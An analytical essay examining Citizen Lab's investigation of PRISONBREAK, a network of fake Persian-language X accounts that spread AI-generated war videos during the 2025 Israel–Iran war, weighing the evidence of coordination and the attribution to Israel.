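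In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to the network's methods by generating videos of wars and disasters from single frames of real footage. They then recompressed the videos, shrank them, removed frames and added a fake news badge. These changes cut the share of fakes caught by detectors specially trained for AI video from 46.0% to 1.4%.

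People are not reliable judges either. Liang and colleagues' reviewers labelled 60.3% of the generated videos as generated, but also 22.8% of the real ones. If a clip had an even chance of being fake, a verdict of "generated" from such a reviewer would raise that chance to about 73%. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested viewers on clips of people speaking to an audience or camera, they recognised only 52.6% of the fakes. Trained examiners may do better, at least with still images. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), professional investigators outperformed all six free tools compared.

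The 2026 results probably make Citizen Lab's task look harder than it was, since many of the test videos came from better generators than anyone had in June 2025. Fittarelli and colleagues could also point to specific errors. A tattoo that disappears between shots is far stronger evidence than a general impression that a video looks wrong. But searching for errors misses fakes that have none, so the network may have posted cleaner AI videos that nobody recognised, and the nine clips of 13 June could include some. Finding an earlier copy or a source photograph would do more to settle whether those clips are AI-generated than running them through another detector.

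### How much of the deception needed AI

Nobody has published a breakdown of the network's whole output by method. Citizen Lab's report shows only selected examples, so counting them would not give a reliable percentage. In these examples, the operators used AI to create scenes for which there was no convenient footage, such as a riot in a bank queue, three famous singers calling for revolution, or Khamenei in an ambulance. For the balcony protests, they cropped or dubbed existing recordings. They forged news using invented headlines and the BBC's identity, though one of the fake bulletins reused the Evin clip.

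AI was therefore essential to some of the most striking fakes but not to the operation as a whole. Without it, the network could still have run the 8 o'clock cry, forged the BBC article, spread rumours about banks and salaries, and exploited the water shortage. In many of these posts, the false part was the caption or the identity of the person posting. The recycled protest videos were probably real recordings, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged them. The lie was that @amirhosstav had filmed one of them in his own street.

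## How the accounts were shown to be fake and coordinated

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as accounts acting together with the deliberate intent of deceiving other users, so an investigator has to show both coordination and deceit. Passing off other people's videos as one's own or posting agreed hashtags together is not enough to make @amirhosstav part of an influence operation, because real people and real activists do these things too. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with high confidence that PRISONBREAK involved both coordination and deceit, and thought it almost certain that a professional team ran the accounts.

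### From 37 accounts to 53

Linvill's team at Clemson had grouped its 37 accounts by five shared traits: posting hours, use of X's website, anonymous pictures, repeated content and a long silence after being created in 2023. Citizen Lab then gathered what outsiders can see on X, including creation dates, biographies, links, followers, user IDs and partly masked email addresses. It does not say how it found the other 16 accounts, which traits those accounts had to share, or how many candidates it rejected.

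Fittarelli and colleagues had no access to X's internal records, which could probably have settled whether the accounts were fake and coordinated. Platforms normally keep users' full email addresses and the IP addresses they log in from. If dozens of supposed Iranians had logged in from one office, those records would have been enough to show it, without any study of the accounts' hashtags.

They rely instead on five signals, four of which were already on Clemson's list. The team chose the 37 accounts for traits such as posting at the same times from the same website, so the figures partly reflect that choice. The figures still matter, because few unrelated accounts would pass all of Clemson's filters at once. The email domain is the most valuable of the five signals because it was not on the list.

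### A shared email domain

About half of the 53 accounts, including @KarNiloufar, had registered with email addresses whose masked domains all appeared as the letter b followed by eight hidden characters, a dot and three more hidden characters. The researchers may have used this pattern to find some of the 16 additional accounts, but even if all 16 had it, roughly ten of the original 37 must have had it too.

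Fittarelli and colleagues could not identify the domain. They ruled out the big webmail services and btinternet.com, which has one letter too many, and suggested that the domain might be obscure or private. The mask doesn't establish that, because bellsouth.net, for example, which belonged to a former American telephone company, also has the right number of letters, though nothing suggests that the operators used it. Two different domains could also look identical behind the mask. Even so, it would be a remarkable coincidence for half of a group of unrelated Iranians to have addresses of this unusual shape.

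The accounts might share this pattern simply because they use an email provider popular in Iran. Fittarelli and colleagues don't name such a provider, but they also don't report how often the same mask appears on ordinary Persian-language accounts.

Alternatively, the operators may have bought the accounts ready-made. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 online marketplaces between February and June 2024, including 3,319 on X. A dealer who registers accounts in batches might well use a single email domain, in which case the shared domain would point to a common seller but not necessarily to a common operator. Even then, the personas would hardly be genuine, since the median asking price across the five platforms studied was $157 and a real Tehran resident could open an account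 for free.

### Created in 2023, silent until 2025

Citizen Lab lists 32 of the 53 accounts as created in August or September 2023, and another nine as created in April 2023. Some of this clustering may have an innocent explanation. Mahsa Amini's death in custody had set off the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, and Iranians may have joined X around its first anniversary, on 16 September 2023, to talk about it.

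But people who join for that reason usually post something of their own. Only about 0.5% of the network's posts date from before January 2025, when the accounts became active, and all of those were reposts of other people's material.

One person returning to X after more than a year away would mean nothing, but some fifty people doing so in the same month is much harder to explain. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) give sudden activity after a long dormant period as an example of a suspicious change. They also found that accounts in the same campaign tend to change their behaviour in very similar ways. They point out that genuine users change too, and that in some campaigns the fake accounts looked much like ordinary ones by this measure.

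The PRISONBREAK accounts may have posted more than is now visible. In *Disinformation Warfare*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) studied about 1,000 Twitter accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to post propaganda under false identities. Some of the accounts had deleted their old tweets and changed their names to take on new identities. If someone had deleted the PRISONBREAK accounts' posts in 2024, the accounts would now look much like ones that had hardly ever posted. That would be consistent with someone having bought them from a dealer, but it would not make them any more likely to belong to ordinary Iranians.

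### Office hours and X's website

The network's posting usually picked up at 06:00 UTC (9:30 a.m. in Tehran), rose sharply from 07:00 and declined after 15:00, with very little between 21:00 and 06:00. Fittarelli and colleagues call this inconsistent with an organic community posting at random times of day. That comparison is weak because people sleep, so no real community posts at random times. Zannettou and colleagues found a daily rhythm among both the Russian trolls and ordinary users.

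The drop in activity in the evenings is more telling, because the network was winding down at around 6:30 p.m., when people with jobs have more time for X. The recycled balcony videos were an exception. They went out at around nine, presumably because footage of an eight o'clock protest would not have been believable if posted earlier. Figures for each day of the week would be useful, since office staff take weekends off, but Fittarelli and colleagues publish none. The hours also fit a working day in Israel, among other places, though that bears on who ran the accounts and not on whether they were fake.

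At least 75% of the posts came through X's website, which suggested to Fittarelli and colleagues that staff were posting from workstations. They cite an article in The Conversation, which reports that Russian trolls also favoured the website. Zannettou and colleagues report that 50.1% of the trolls' tweets came from it, compared with 6.1% of tweets by a random sample of users.

That eight-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference, because another 32.6% of the ordinary users' tweets came from TweetDeck, a dashboard that people mostly used on computers, against 8.3% of the trolls'. Together, the website and TweetDeck account for 58.4% of the trolls' tweets and 38.7% of the ordinary users'. These tweets also date from 2016 and 2017, and Fittarelli and colleagues offer no comparison with ordinary Persian-language users in 2025. Someone who posts from a work computer, or opens X in a phone's browser,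 could easily produce the same signal.

### Hidden faces and invented lives

In 30 of the 53 profile photos, something partly or completely hides the face. Most of the pictures also appear on the image-sharing site Pinterest, and two come from stock photo sites. Fittarelli and colleagues consider this a strong sign of fakery when combined with the other evidence. On its own, it is the weakest of the five signals, because real Iranians who call for the overthrow of their government also have good reason to hide their faces and might use a stranger's picture to do so.

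The personas have few other personal details apart from the events they claim to be living through. Their biographies contain nothing that would identify anyone, although @KarNiloufar's links to a Telegram channel called Womens1404, apparently named after the Iranian year 1404, which began in March 2025.

Some of these claims can be checked, and they are better evidence of deceit than the photographs. Three accounts presented other people's videos as scenes from their own neighbourhoods. Two of them, @nnikafaz43 and @Eldenminareza, did so less than four minutes apart on the evening of 23 June, according to the posts' serial numbers. This suggests coordination, because two strangers would be unlikely to tell the same kind of lie, with different stolen videos, at almost the same moment. In Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), a notice about a podcast interview, Fittarelli describes the operators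 as "trying to fake grassroots support for a campaign that was completely artificial".

### Why the signals are stronger together

Each signal has an innocent explanation, but the explanations are largely unrelated, so for all of them to be true, several separate coincidences would have to affect the same small group of accounts. Fear of arrest might explain why someone hides their face, but not why they share an unusual email domain with two dozen others. Someone with a desk job might post through the website and at those hours, but that wouldn't explain why the accounts were silent until January 2025.

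Researchers have tried to put this reasoning into numbers. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, calculated how much two accounts would overlap by chance, given how active they are and how popular the things they share are. This can change the verdict completely. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity in their hashtags. Chance would produce that much overlap less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one. Clemson's observation about identical hashtag strings would be more persuasive with a baseline like this, since thousands of Iranians were using the same popular tags during the war. (An identical string is still harder to explain than a shared tag.)

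Silva and colleagues then multiplied the evidence from reposts, hashtags and links, and did the same across each account's possible partners. This worked modestly better than using only the strongest indicator or partner. Given one account from a known operation and one ordinary account, the best version ranked the operation's account as more suspicious about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a Venezuelan operation to 34% on an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers warn that their indicators are not independent, so the product is not a true probability.

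The evidence against PRISONBREAK has the same problem. To use invented numbers, if each of the five signals were five times as likely in a fake network as in a group of real users, and the signals were independent, together they would multiply the odds of fakery by 3,125. But one account dealer could explain both the email domain and the bunched creation dates, and one office could explain both the posting hours and the use of the website. Counting each of these pairs once leaves three signals and a factor of 125. If hidden faces are just as likely among real users, the factor falls to 25.

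A factor of 25 would still be strong evidence, even without the stolen videos and the forged news, so high confidence in the network as a whole seems justified. It is harder to be sure about each account, and a real person could be on the list by mistake. The 75% and 99.5% are totals for all posts, so a few busy accounts could dominate them, and Fittarelli and colleagues publish no table showing which accounts had which signals.

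### The link to @TelAviv_Tehran

The account @TelAviv_Tehran dates from May 2025. Its openly AI-generated presenter, "Sarina", is supposedly a reporter from Iran and mocks the country's leaders in her videos. The account also promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians and calls for an uprising. Fittarelli and colleagues treat it as separate from PRISONBREAK but probably coordinated with it.

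Part of Citizen Lab's evidence comes from one @TelAviv_Tehran post with 163 reposts. Because of X's limits, Citizen Lab could examine only 83 of the accounts that reposted it. Of these, 70 appeared to repost for money, and all 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

The perfect overlap doesn't prove a connection, because a company selling reposts has many customers, and the same 70 accounts could promote two unconnected ones. It would help to know how many other clients' posts those accounts had shared. The one account that Fittarelli and colleagues show is called @Cryptogran51861, which suggests that it may have done other kinds of promotion too. They also don't publish the criteria they used to judge the accounts. *Attentional DoS* (2026) mentions a more direct method used by Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, who identified accounts of this kind by buying their services on a black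 market.

The videos are more revealing. @TelAviv_Tehran and the network shared at least five, and the serial numbers show which of the documented posts came first:

| Video | First to post | Time until the other side posted |
|---|---|---|
| Faked Evin strike, 23 June | @KarNiloufar | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Khamenei in the *Downfall* bunker, 24 June | @NPiruzi | 13 minutes |
| Compilation of protests and executions, 25 June | @TelAviv_Tehran | 6 minutes |
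| Madrid billboard, 13–14 August | @TelAviv_Tehran | 18½ hours |
| Fake "Baraye" video, 14–17 August | @Nedakkkhal | almost 3 days |

The Evin clip is weak evidence of coordination, because Israel's foreign minister had posted it well before @TelAviv_Tehran did. The gaps of six and 13 minutes are much stronger evidence. Material moved in both directions, and an outsider would have had to notice, save and repost an obscure account's video within minutes. The captions on the billboard video were also similar. Both sides could still have taken the clips from a third source, such as a Telegram channel.

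Other details suggest that @TelAviv_Tehran was managed separately. It seems to have been registered with Gmail, and some of its posting habits differ from the network's. The account's operators also admit to using AI, while the people behind PRISONBREAK pretended to be ordinary Iranians. Fittarelli and colleagues therefore have only "medium confidence" that the two were at least partly coordinated. That seems about right, since the evidence would also fit two teams that shared a supplier or exchanged material without a common boss.

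### Two accounts that do not fit

Fittarelli and colleagues write that every confirmed account dates from 2023, but their list gives February 2025 for @NPiruzi. This could be a typo, since two other accounts date from February 2023. If the date is right, the operators were still adding accounts after the network became active, and @NPiruzi was not among the accounts that had long been silent. One exception in 53 barely affects the case against the network, but it matters a little more for the link to @TelAviv_Tehran, because @NPiruzi posted the *Downfall* video 13 minutes earlier.

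The other oddity is @nnikafaz43, which Fittarelli and colleagues call a PRISONBREAK account when they discuss its recycled balcony video, but which is missing from their list. They may have omitted it by accident, or its operators may have renamed it before the researchers compiled the list. Including it would bring the total to 54.

On 22 November 2025, seven weeks after Citizen Lab published its findings, X launched a feature worldwide that might help to explain both cases. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, "About this account" shows how often an account has changed its username, how it connects to X and the country or region where it is based. Frequent name changes could also help to identify accounts that once belonged to a dealer.

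The location X shows for an account would be less useful. Axios (2025) reports that people in countries with limited freedom of speech can choose to show only their region, and that X withdrew data on where accounts were created because it was unreliable for old accounts. Iran also blocks X, and RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State* describes how the feature drew attention to a privileged group inside the country with unblocked access. Most other Iranians reach X through virtual private networks, which can make a user in Tehran appear to be in Germany.

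## Who ran the network: the case for Israel and its weak points

Fittarelli and colleagues write that they "cannot conclusively attribute" PRISONBREAK, because researchers cannot get the account records that could identify its operators. Posting hours and email addresses can show that an account is fake but not who pays for it, so they had to infer the sponsor from the network's aims, the timing of its posts and whom it seemed to be working with. They judged that Israel's government was the most likely operator, directly or through a contractor, after comparing it with two other suspects, the US government and the government of some other country.

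### How Citizen Lab compared the suspects

The comparison follows Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Heuer worried that people settle on a favourite theory and collect facts that fit it, without noticing that the same facts fit other theories. In his example, a doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. ACH therefore favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The analyst then checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

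Fittarelli and colleagues marked ten items. "Neutral" here stands for their third mark, which means that an item could be consistent or inconsistent.

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
| Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
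| Professional use of AI video tools | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Consistent use of Persian | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Open calls for an uprising | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account (@TelAviv_Tehran) | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
| Activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration | Consistent | Neutral | Neutral |
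| Posting hours fit a working day in the Middle East | Consistent | Neutral | Consistent for some |
| Resemblance to other campaigns attributed to Israel | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Sa'ar posted the faked Evin video and never retracted it | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |

Nothing in the table counts against Israel, one item counts against the United States, and five count against another government. Fittarelli and colleagues rate the likelihood of responsibility as high for Israel, medium-high for the United States and low for another government. They exclude Iran because it was the network's target.

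These ratings make more sense as a rough measure of how well each explanation fits than as ordinary probabilities. If a single government ran the network, Israel and the United States cannot both be more likely than not to have done it. By that measure, the United States fits almost as well as Israel. Neither CyberScoop nor Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* mentions the possibility that the United States was responsible.

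AI skills and fluent Persian fit all three suspects equally well, so they don't help identify who ran the network. Heuer advised analysts to drop such evidence.

### Did the operators know about the strike in advance?

The most damaging fact for Israel would be that the network knew in advance that Evin was a target, since few people outside Israel's government and armed forces could have known. Fittarelli and colleagues infer this advance knowledge from how quickly the network published its two Evin videos.

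The blast clip went up 48 minutes after the first bomb. The network first mentioned the attack at 11:52, so the operators knew about it by then. If they had prepared nothing in advance, they had between 13 and 48 minutes to make the clip.

Thirteen minutes would be tight but feasible for somebody who did this every day. Whoever made the clip needed a photograph of the gate, which was already online, and one usable result from an image-to-video generator. In mid-2025 commercial generators usually took a few minutes to return a short clip. Farid said in Arab News' *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* that videos from Google's Veo 3 normally ran for eight seconds. A six-second clip therefore didn't require joining several videos together. Removing the colour and adding a camera label would have taken a few more minutes.

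In the week of the strike, Linvill told CBS News that AI was doing nothing that older technology couldn't, only doing it "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale". He was discussing a different fake Evin video. Faster tools make a quick fake weaker evidence of planning. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, written during the same war, gives journalists about 30 minutes to find genuine footage of a breaking story before misleading videos swamp it, and warns that this window is shrinking. Most of those videos are old clips with new captions, which take only a search to find, so the comparison is not close, but a fake at 48 minutes is still not startlingly early.

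@TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated video of the burning prison within four minutes of the blast clip. Both videos may have been ready and held for a signal, but two teams reacting to the same news at about the same speed would also have posted that close together. AI video with synchronised sound had become available only months earlier, according to Alimardani and Gregory, so even a talking presenter no longer required days of studio work.

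Some details fit a rushed operation better than one prepared in advance. The clip used a photograph with bare shrubs, although the bombing took place in summer, and its camera label was not in Persian. With days to spare, its maker could have fixed both. The network also did not mention Evin for the first 35 minutes of the bombing, but an operator who knew the plan might have waited for a genuine report to avoid being suspiciously early.

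Nor is there much sign that the operators knew about the opening attack on 13 June, which Israel had far more reason to keep secret. Fittarelli and colleagues write that the network was sharing scenes of unrest at the same time as Israel began bombing, in the early morning. But the earliest of the three network posts from that day that they link to went out after noon in Tehran. A team that had read the morning's news could have posted all three. (Israel could also have kept a contractor in the dark about the start of the war and told it about Evin ten days later.)

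The edited video, which came out within an hour of the end of the bombing, seems to have impressed Fittarelli and colleagues more. But the operators could have started work when they heard about the first explosions rather than when the bombing ended, which gives them at least 73 minutes and perhaps as many as 108. Footage of guards abusing detainees was already in circulation, and a network devoted to overthrowing the government might well have had some on file.

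The edited video shows that the operation was well organised. Somebody put it together and wrote a matching appeal while other accounts were posting about the explosions, which suggests a staffed office with an editor on duty on a Monday morning. The staff could have done this without knowing beforehand that Evin was the next target.

Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group could "conceivably" have worked this fast without notice, but they think advance preparation more likely. In their conclusions they go further, calling it "highly unlikely" that outsiders without knowledge of Israel's plans could have prepared the material in time. They also read the balcony protests of the previous three days as a build-up to the Evin clip, and the sequence does look planned. The timing is some evidence of foreknowledge, but "highly unlikely" is too strong, because a team can plan how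 it will exploit a dramatic strike without knowing which strike is coming.

Nobody has established when the bomb hit the main gate, and the answer could change this. If it fell after 12:05:43, @KarNiloufar posted the footage before the explosion happened, which only foreknowledge or a lucky guess could explain. The gate would be an obvious guess for anyone faking a picture of Evin under attack. If the Telegram channel mentioned by Taouk and Hair had the clip first, whoever ran that channel might be the one who had foreknowledge.

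A story from an Israeli intelligence source relates to the network's other theme that day, freeing the prisoners. According to Fox News, the source shared WhatsApp messages in which an agent contacted the adult son of Evin's director shortly before the strike. The agent told him to persuade his father to release political prisoners if he wanted his father to live. One message read "It will happen in a few minutes", according to Iran International (2025), a Persian-language broadcaster based in London. Tehran's prison authorities dismissed the story and said the director was inspecting the wards when the bombs fell.

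If the messages are genuine, Israeli intelligence was trying to get the prison doors opened at almost the same time as the network began telling people to go and open them. That would be better evidence of a connection than how quickly the clip appeared. But nobody has verified the messages, the source had an obvious interest in making Israeli intelligence look formidable, and Fox News published them five days after the network's appeals appeared on X. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the attack that summer, knew of no advance warning.

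### How much depends on a few doubtful items

Fittarelli and colleagues list prior knowledge and synchronised timing as separate items, but timing is their only evidence of prior knowledge, so they count some of the same posts twice. The overlap is only partial, because the synchronised posting covers the whole war, while the claim of prior knowledge concerns the two Evin videos. Still, prior knowledge is a conclusion and should not be listed in the table with the observations that led to it.

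The argument that PRISONBREAK resembles other Israeli campaigns depends on those campaigns having been correctly attributed to Israel. Fittarelli and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalists Jack Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language online advertisements that apparently sought recruits for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. One advertisement, which last ran on 7 June, six days before the war, used a picture of an infant to lead people to a form encouraging Iranians to help overthrow their government. That campaign had the same goal as PRISONBREAK but worked quite differently. A newspaper investigation published just after Citizen Lab's report gave stronger evidence of Israeli campaigns in Persian, though Dawn treats the operation it exposed as separate.

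It would also be fairer to mark an Israeli campaign for regime change as "neutral" than as evidence against US responsibility, since two allies can run similar campaigns. The United States has used fake accounts against Iran before. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika described fake accounts that promoted American interests in Persian and several other languages, and Meta later linked the accounts on its own platforms to people associated with the US military.

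This matters because it is the only item that Fittarelli and colleagues mark as inconsistent with American responsibility. Their written explanation is harsher on the American hypothesis than their table. There they describe Sa'ar's post, the promotion of a pro-Israel account and the Middle Eastern posting hours as inconsistent with it, although they mark all three as neutral in the table. The number of inconsistent items therefore depends a good deal on which judgements one accepts:

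| Version of the table | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Without prior knowledge | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Without the resemblance to other campaigns | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All ten items, with the three harsher judgements from the text | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Israel never scores worse than the other two explanations, and some other government always scores worst. The United States ranges from a tie with Israel to clearly behind it. Even a tie would not make the two equally likely, because evidence can be more probable under one explanation without contradicting the other, and ACH's simple marks don't record that difference. Ten items fit Israel, while only three clearly fit the United States, and two of those fit every explanation.

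The arguments against the United States as the operator vary in quality. Fittarelli and colleagues note that American officials seem not to have known in advance about Israel's attack on Hamas officials in Doha on 9 September 2025. But Israel had special reason to keep that plan from the United States, because Qatar is an American partner that hosts a large US base. In Iran, the United States had joined the war the day before the Evin strike and probably knew much more about Israel's plans.

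Trump's public position is a better argument against American responsibility. He posted in support of regime change on 22 June, but the network had been telling Iranians to rise up since at least 15 June. This too is only suggestive, because a covert American programme might have had that aim before the president announced it. The friendship between Israelis and Iranians that @TelAviv_Tehran promotes is also a much more natural theme for Israel than for Washington.

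That last argument depends on the link between the network and @TelAviv_Tehran, in which Fittarelli and colleagues had only medium confidence. The table lists the link without that qualification, and the text describes it as "explicit promotion" of the account by PRISONBREAK. Their examples show only that the network and @TelAviv_Tehran posted the same videos, and that the same apparently paid accounts reposted them. None shows a network account recommending @TelAviv_Tehran.

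### The foreign minister's post

Sa'ar's use of the clip is the only piece of evidence that involves a named Israeli official. Fittarelli and colleagues mark it as inconsistent with a third government having run the network, but Sa'ar could have shared the clip no matter who made it. Editors at several large news organisations believed it was real, and a minister whose government had just bombed the prison had good reason to like it.

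If Sa'ar knew that the clip came from a covert Israeli operation, posting it was strange, because the post drew forensic experts' attention to the clip within a day and publicly tied the Israeli government to it. Perhaps colleagues sent the clip to Sa'ar or the ministry's staff without explaining where it came from. In that case, Israel could be responsible for the operation without anyone having meant to expose it. The failure to retract the post is weak evidence either way, because politicians often leave mistakes online.

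The strongest argument for taking the post seriously is that it would be a remarkable coincidence for Sa'ar's staff to pick up a clip that only a few hundred people had seen, from an obscure Persian-language account. If the clip was already everywhere, they could easily have come across it. Fittarelli and colleagues give no figures for how widely it had spread on X and Telegram by 13:10. Comparing Sa'ar's file with the earlier copies might also show which one it came from, since each platform compresses and sometimes resizes video in its own way. Until someone does that work, the post fits Israeli responsibility but barely raises its probability.

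### Office hours, clocks and weekends

The network was busiest from 06:00 to 15:00 UTC. In summer that is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Israel and 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Berlin or Paris, and both look like office days. Activity rose steeply at 07:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Berlin and Paris, so the hours fit Central Europe at least as well as the Middle East. They count against an office in Washington, where staff would have been working from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m., although the US government has plenty of staff in other time zones.

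Fittarelli and colleagues also treat the start of activity on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration, as consistent with Israel and neutral for the other candidates. They don't explain why Israel would begin then. A ceasefire in Gaza took effect the same day, so someone looking for an Israeli motive could point to either event, and almost any date that month would have had some event nearby.

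The date has another feature that they do not mention. It was a Sunday, when the Israeli working week begins and offices in Europe and the United States are shut. The network posts that they link to contain a similar hint. From the day of the ceasefire with Iran onwards, these posts fall on ten different dates between 24 June and 20 August. None is a Friday or a Saturday, the Israeli weekend, and one is a Sunday. (The network did post on Fridays and Saturdays during the war, when an office would hardly have kept normal hours.)

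Ten dates prove very little. If they were chosen at random, they would all miss Friday and Saturday about 3% of the time, and the actual chance is rather higher because several of the dates are consecutive. Egypt and Saudi Arabia also have the same weekend as Israel. But Clemson has access to far more of the network's posts, and counting them by day of the week could distinguish a European office from an Israeli one. Fittarelli and colleagues left the days without posts out of their activity chart to make it easier to read. Those days might be the most informative, especially if they cluster on Jewish, Iranian or Christian holidays.

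Researchers could also check the network's hours of activity against clock changes, without X's cooperation. Israel moved its clocks forward on 28 March 2025, while Iran no longer changes its clocks. If the network's daily activity began an hour earlier in UTC from that date, its operators were not following Tehran time. This test would distinguish Israel from Iran, Turkey or the Gulf states, but would barely distinguish it from Germany, where clocks changed two days later.

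### Suspects missing from the comparison

All three hypotheses are about governments. An analyst who uses analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can only rank the explanations on the list, and this list omits exile organisations, private donors and volunteer groups, as well as a joint Israeli and American operation.

Ynet reports that the researchers considered other possibilities. It quotes them as calling the operation's scale "relatively small for a nation known for its cyber and intelligence capabilities". It also says they suggested that an Iranian opposition group might have exploited the war, or that Iranian intelligence might have set a trap for dissidents. Neither the quotation nor the suggestions appear in Citizen Lab's report. Someone may have said this to Ynet in an interview, but Ynet does not say who.

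A well-funded exile organisation would also fit most of the evidence in the table. Its members would write natural Persian, want an uprising and have access to the same AI tools. Many opponents of the Islamic Republic, monarchists above all, favour friendship with Israel, so the link to @TelAviv_Tehran would not count against such a group. An office in Europe would explain the posting hours, but not the posts on Sundays. Sa'ar could just as easily have picked up a clip made by exiles. Only prior knowledge of the strike would clearly count against them, and that item has the weakest support.

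Volunteers fit the evidence much less well. They post in the evening, in their spare time, and do not usually register dozens of accounts and leave them almost unused for well over a year. The same habits would be odd, though not impossible, for an exile group with paid staff. It would need money, patience and a willingness to invent Iranian personas when it had real members who could speak for it. An exile group might also have been working with Israel, so the two explanations are not mutually exclusive.

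The least convincing possibility is that Iran ran the network as a trap for dissidents. The published posts asked people to shout from balconies, withdraw cash and march on a prison, none of which would give an intelligence service a list of names. @KarNiloufar linked to a Telegram channel where followers could have identified themselves, but Fittarelli and colleagues report no attempt to collect names there. Iranian intelligence would also have had to spread videos celebrating the bombing of its own facility during a war. Iran probably did not run the network, though being the target is not enough to rule it out.

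Israel remains the best single explanation, partly for reasons that the table leaves out. Israel was fighting the war that the network supported, and its ministers publicly described the Evin strike much as the network did under false names. It also had the money and access to firms with experience in influence operations. An exile organisation would share the motive, but no evidence yet connects any particular one to the accounts. Calling Israel the "most likely" operator therefore seems justified. A professional exile operation is probably a more likely alternative than a third government, though Citizen Lab compared Israel only with the latter.

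### What Israel, X and other researchers have said

Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked about Citizen Lab's findings, and an Israeli official later gave NPR a denial without supporting evidence. Neither response is much evidence either way, because governments tend to deny covert operations or refuse to discuss them whether or not the accusation is true.

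X has the most relevant data but has not addressed the question of who ran the network. When CBS News asked about AI-generated videos of the war in June 2025, an X spokesperson pointed to Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. Citizen Lab sent X the list of 53 accounts on 30 September and had received no answer when it published its report two days later. X had enough time to acknowledge the message, but little time to investigate the accounts.

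Outside researchers have mostly repeated the attribution without testing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, described the operation as "probably conducted by Israel" and reproduced Citizen Lab's key findings. Alimardani and Gregory had called the blast clip "the Israeli footage" in July, but they meant that Israel's foreign minister had posted it, and they offered no evidence about who made it. Neither Schneier nor Alimardani and Gregory carried out a second investigation of the accounts, so their references to Israel do not independently confirm who ran PRISONBREAK.

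### The records that would settle it

X's email and login records would be the obvious place to start identifying the operators, though a VPN can hide where people log in from. Phone numbers and any payments to X would be harder to disguise. Google holds similar records for the YouTube channel that hosted the fake "Baraye", and Telegram does for the channel linked from @KarNiloufar's profile.

An AI company may also know who made the Evin clip. If the maker used a commercial service, the company behind it may have a record of an account uploading a photograph of the prison gate on or before 23 June 2025. The date of that upload would do much to settle whether the maker knew of the strike in advance. Google's tools embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, so checking the clip for it might show whether the maker used one of them. OpenAI has given similar help before, as one of the companies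 that flagged the Israeli firm STOIC in 2024. If the operators ran a model on their own computers, no company would have such a record.

In a later investigation, Citizen Lab had better technical traces and could name both a company and the government whose employees it trained. Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) examined the digital infrastructure of BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations, and identified a training programme that BlackCore had provided to government employees in Angola. The programme included the launch of a supervised influence operation. For PRISONBREAK, Citizen Lab published X accounts, a YouTube channel and a Telegram link, all on platforms that other companies control.

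Even a company's name would not identify the client on its own. Israeli firms have worked for clients all over the world, so an office in Tel Aviv could have been serving the Israeli government, a foreign government or a wealthy Iranian exile. Investigators would need a contract, a record of payment or an insider willing to talk.

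## How far the posts travelled and whether they moved anyone

Some PRISONBREAK posts got tens of thousands of views, but very few drew much visible response. No published evidence shows that anyone in Iran did what the accounts asked.

### How the accounts looked for an audience

The operators posted in X Communities, discussion groups that users set up and run around a topic. Three of the groups that Fittarelli and colleagues name were for opponents of the Iranian government: the Constitutionalist Association (2,900 members), Jina Mahsa | Iran's Revolution (5,400) and the Iranian Youth Union (6,700). On 23 June @moharezjavan shared one of @KarNiloufar's Evin videos with the Youth Union. Its serial number dates the post to 13:24 Tehran time, about an hour after the last strike.

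The four groups had 32,600 members between them, or fewer if some people belonged to more than one. The largest, with 17,600 members, was a Persian-language "Follow Back" community, whose members promise to follow one another. This is a quick way to gain followers, but people who join such a group mostly want an audience of their own.

The accounts also reposted each other. At least seven reposted @Sepideh7895's dubbed balcony video, and at least nine reposted, quoted or replied to the AI-generated pictures of Khamenei in an ambulance. These interactions make a post look more popular and show it to each account's followers, but they achieve little if those followers are mostly other fake accounts or people from the follow-back group.

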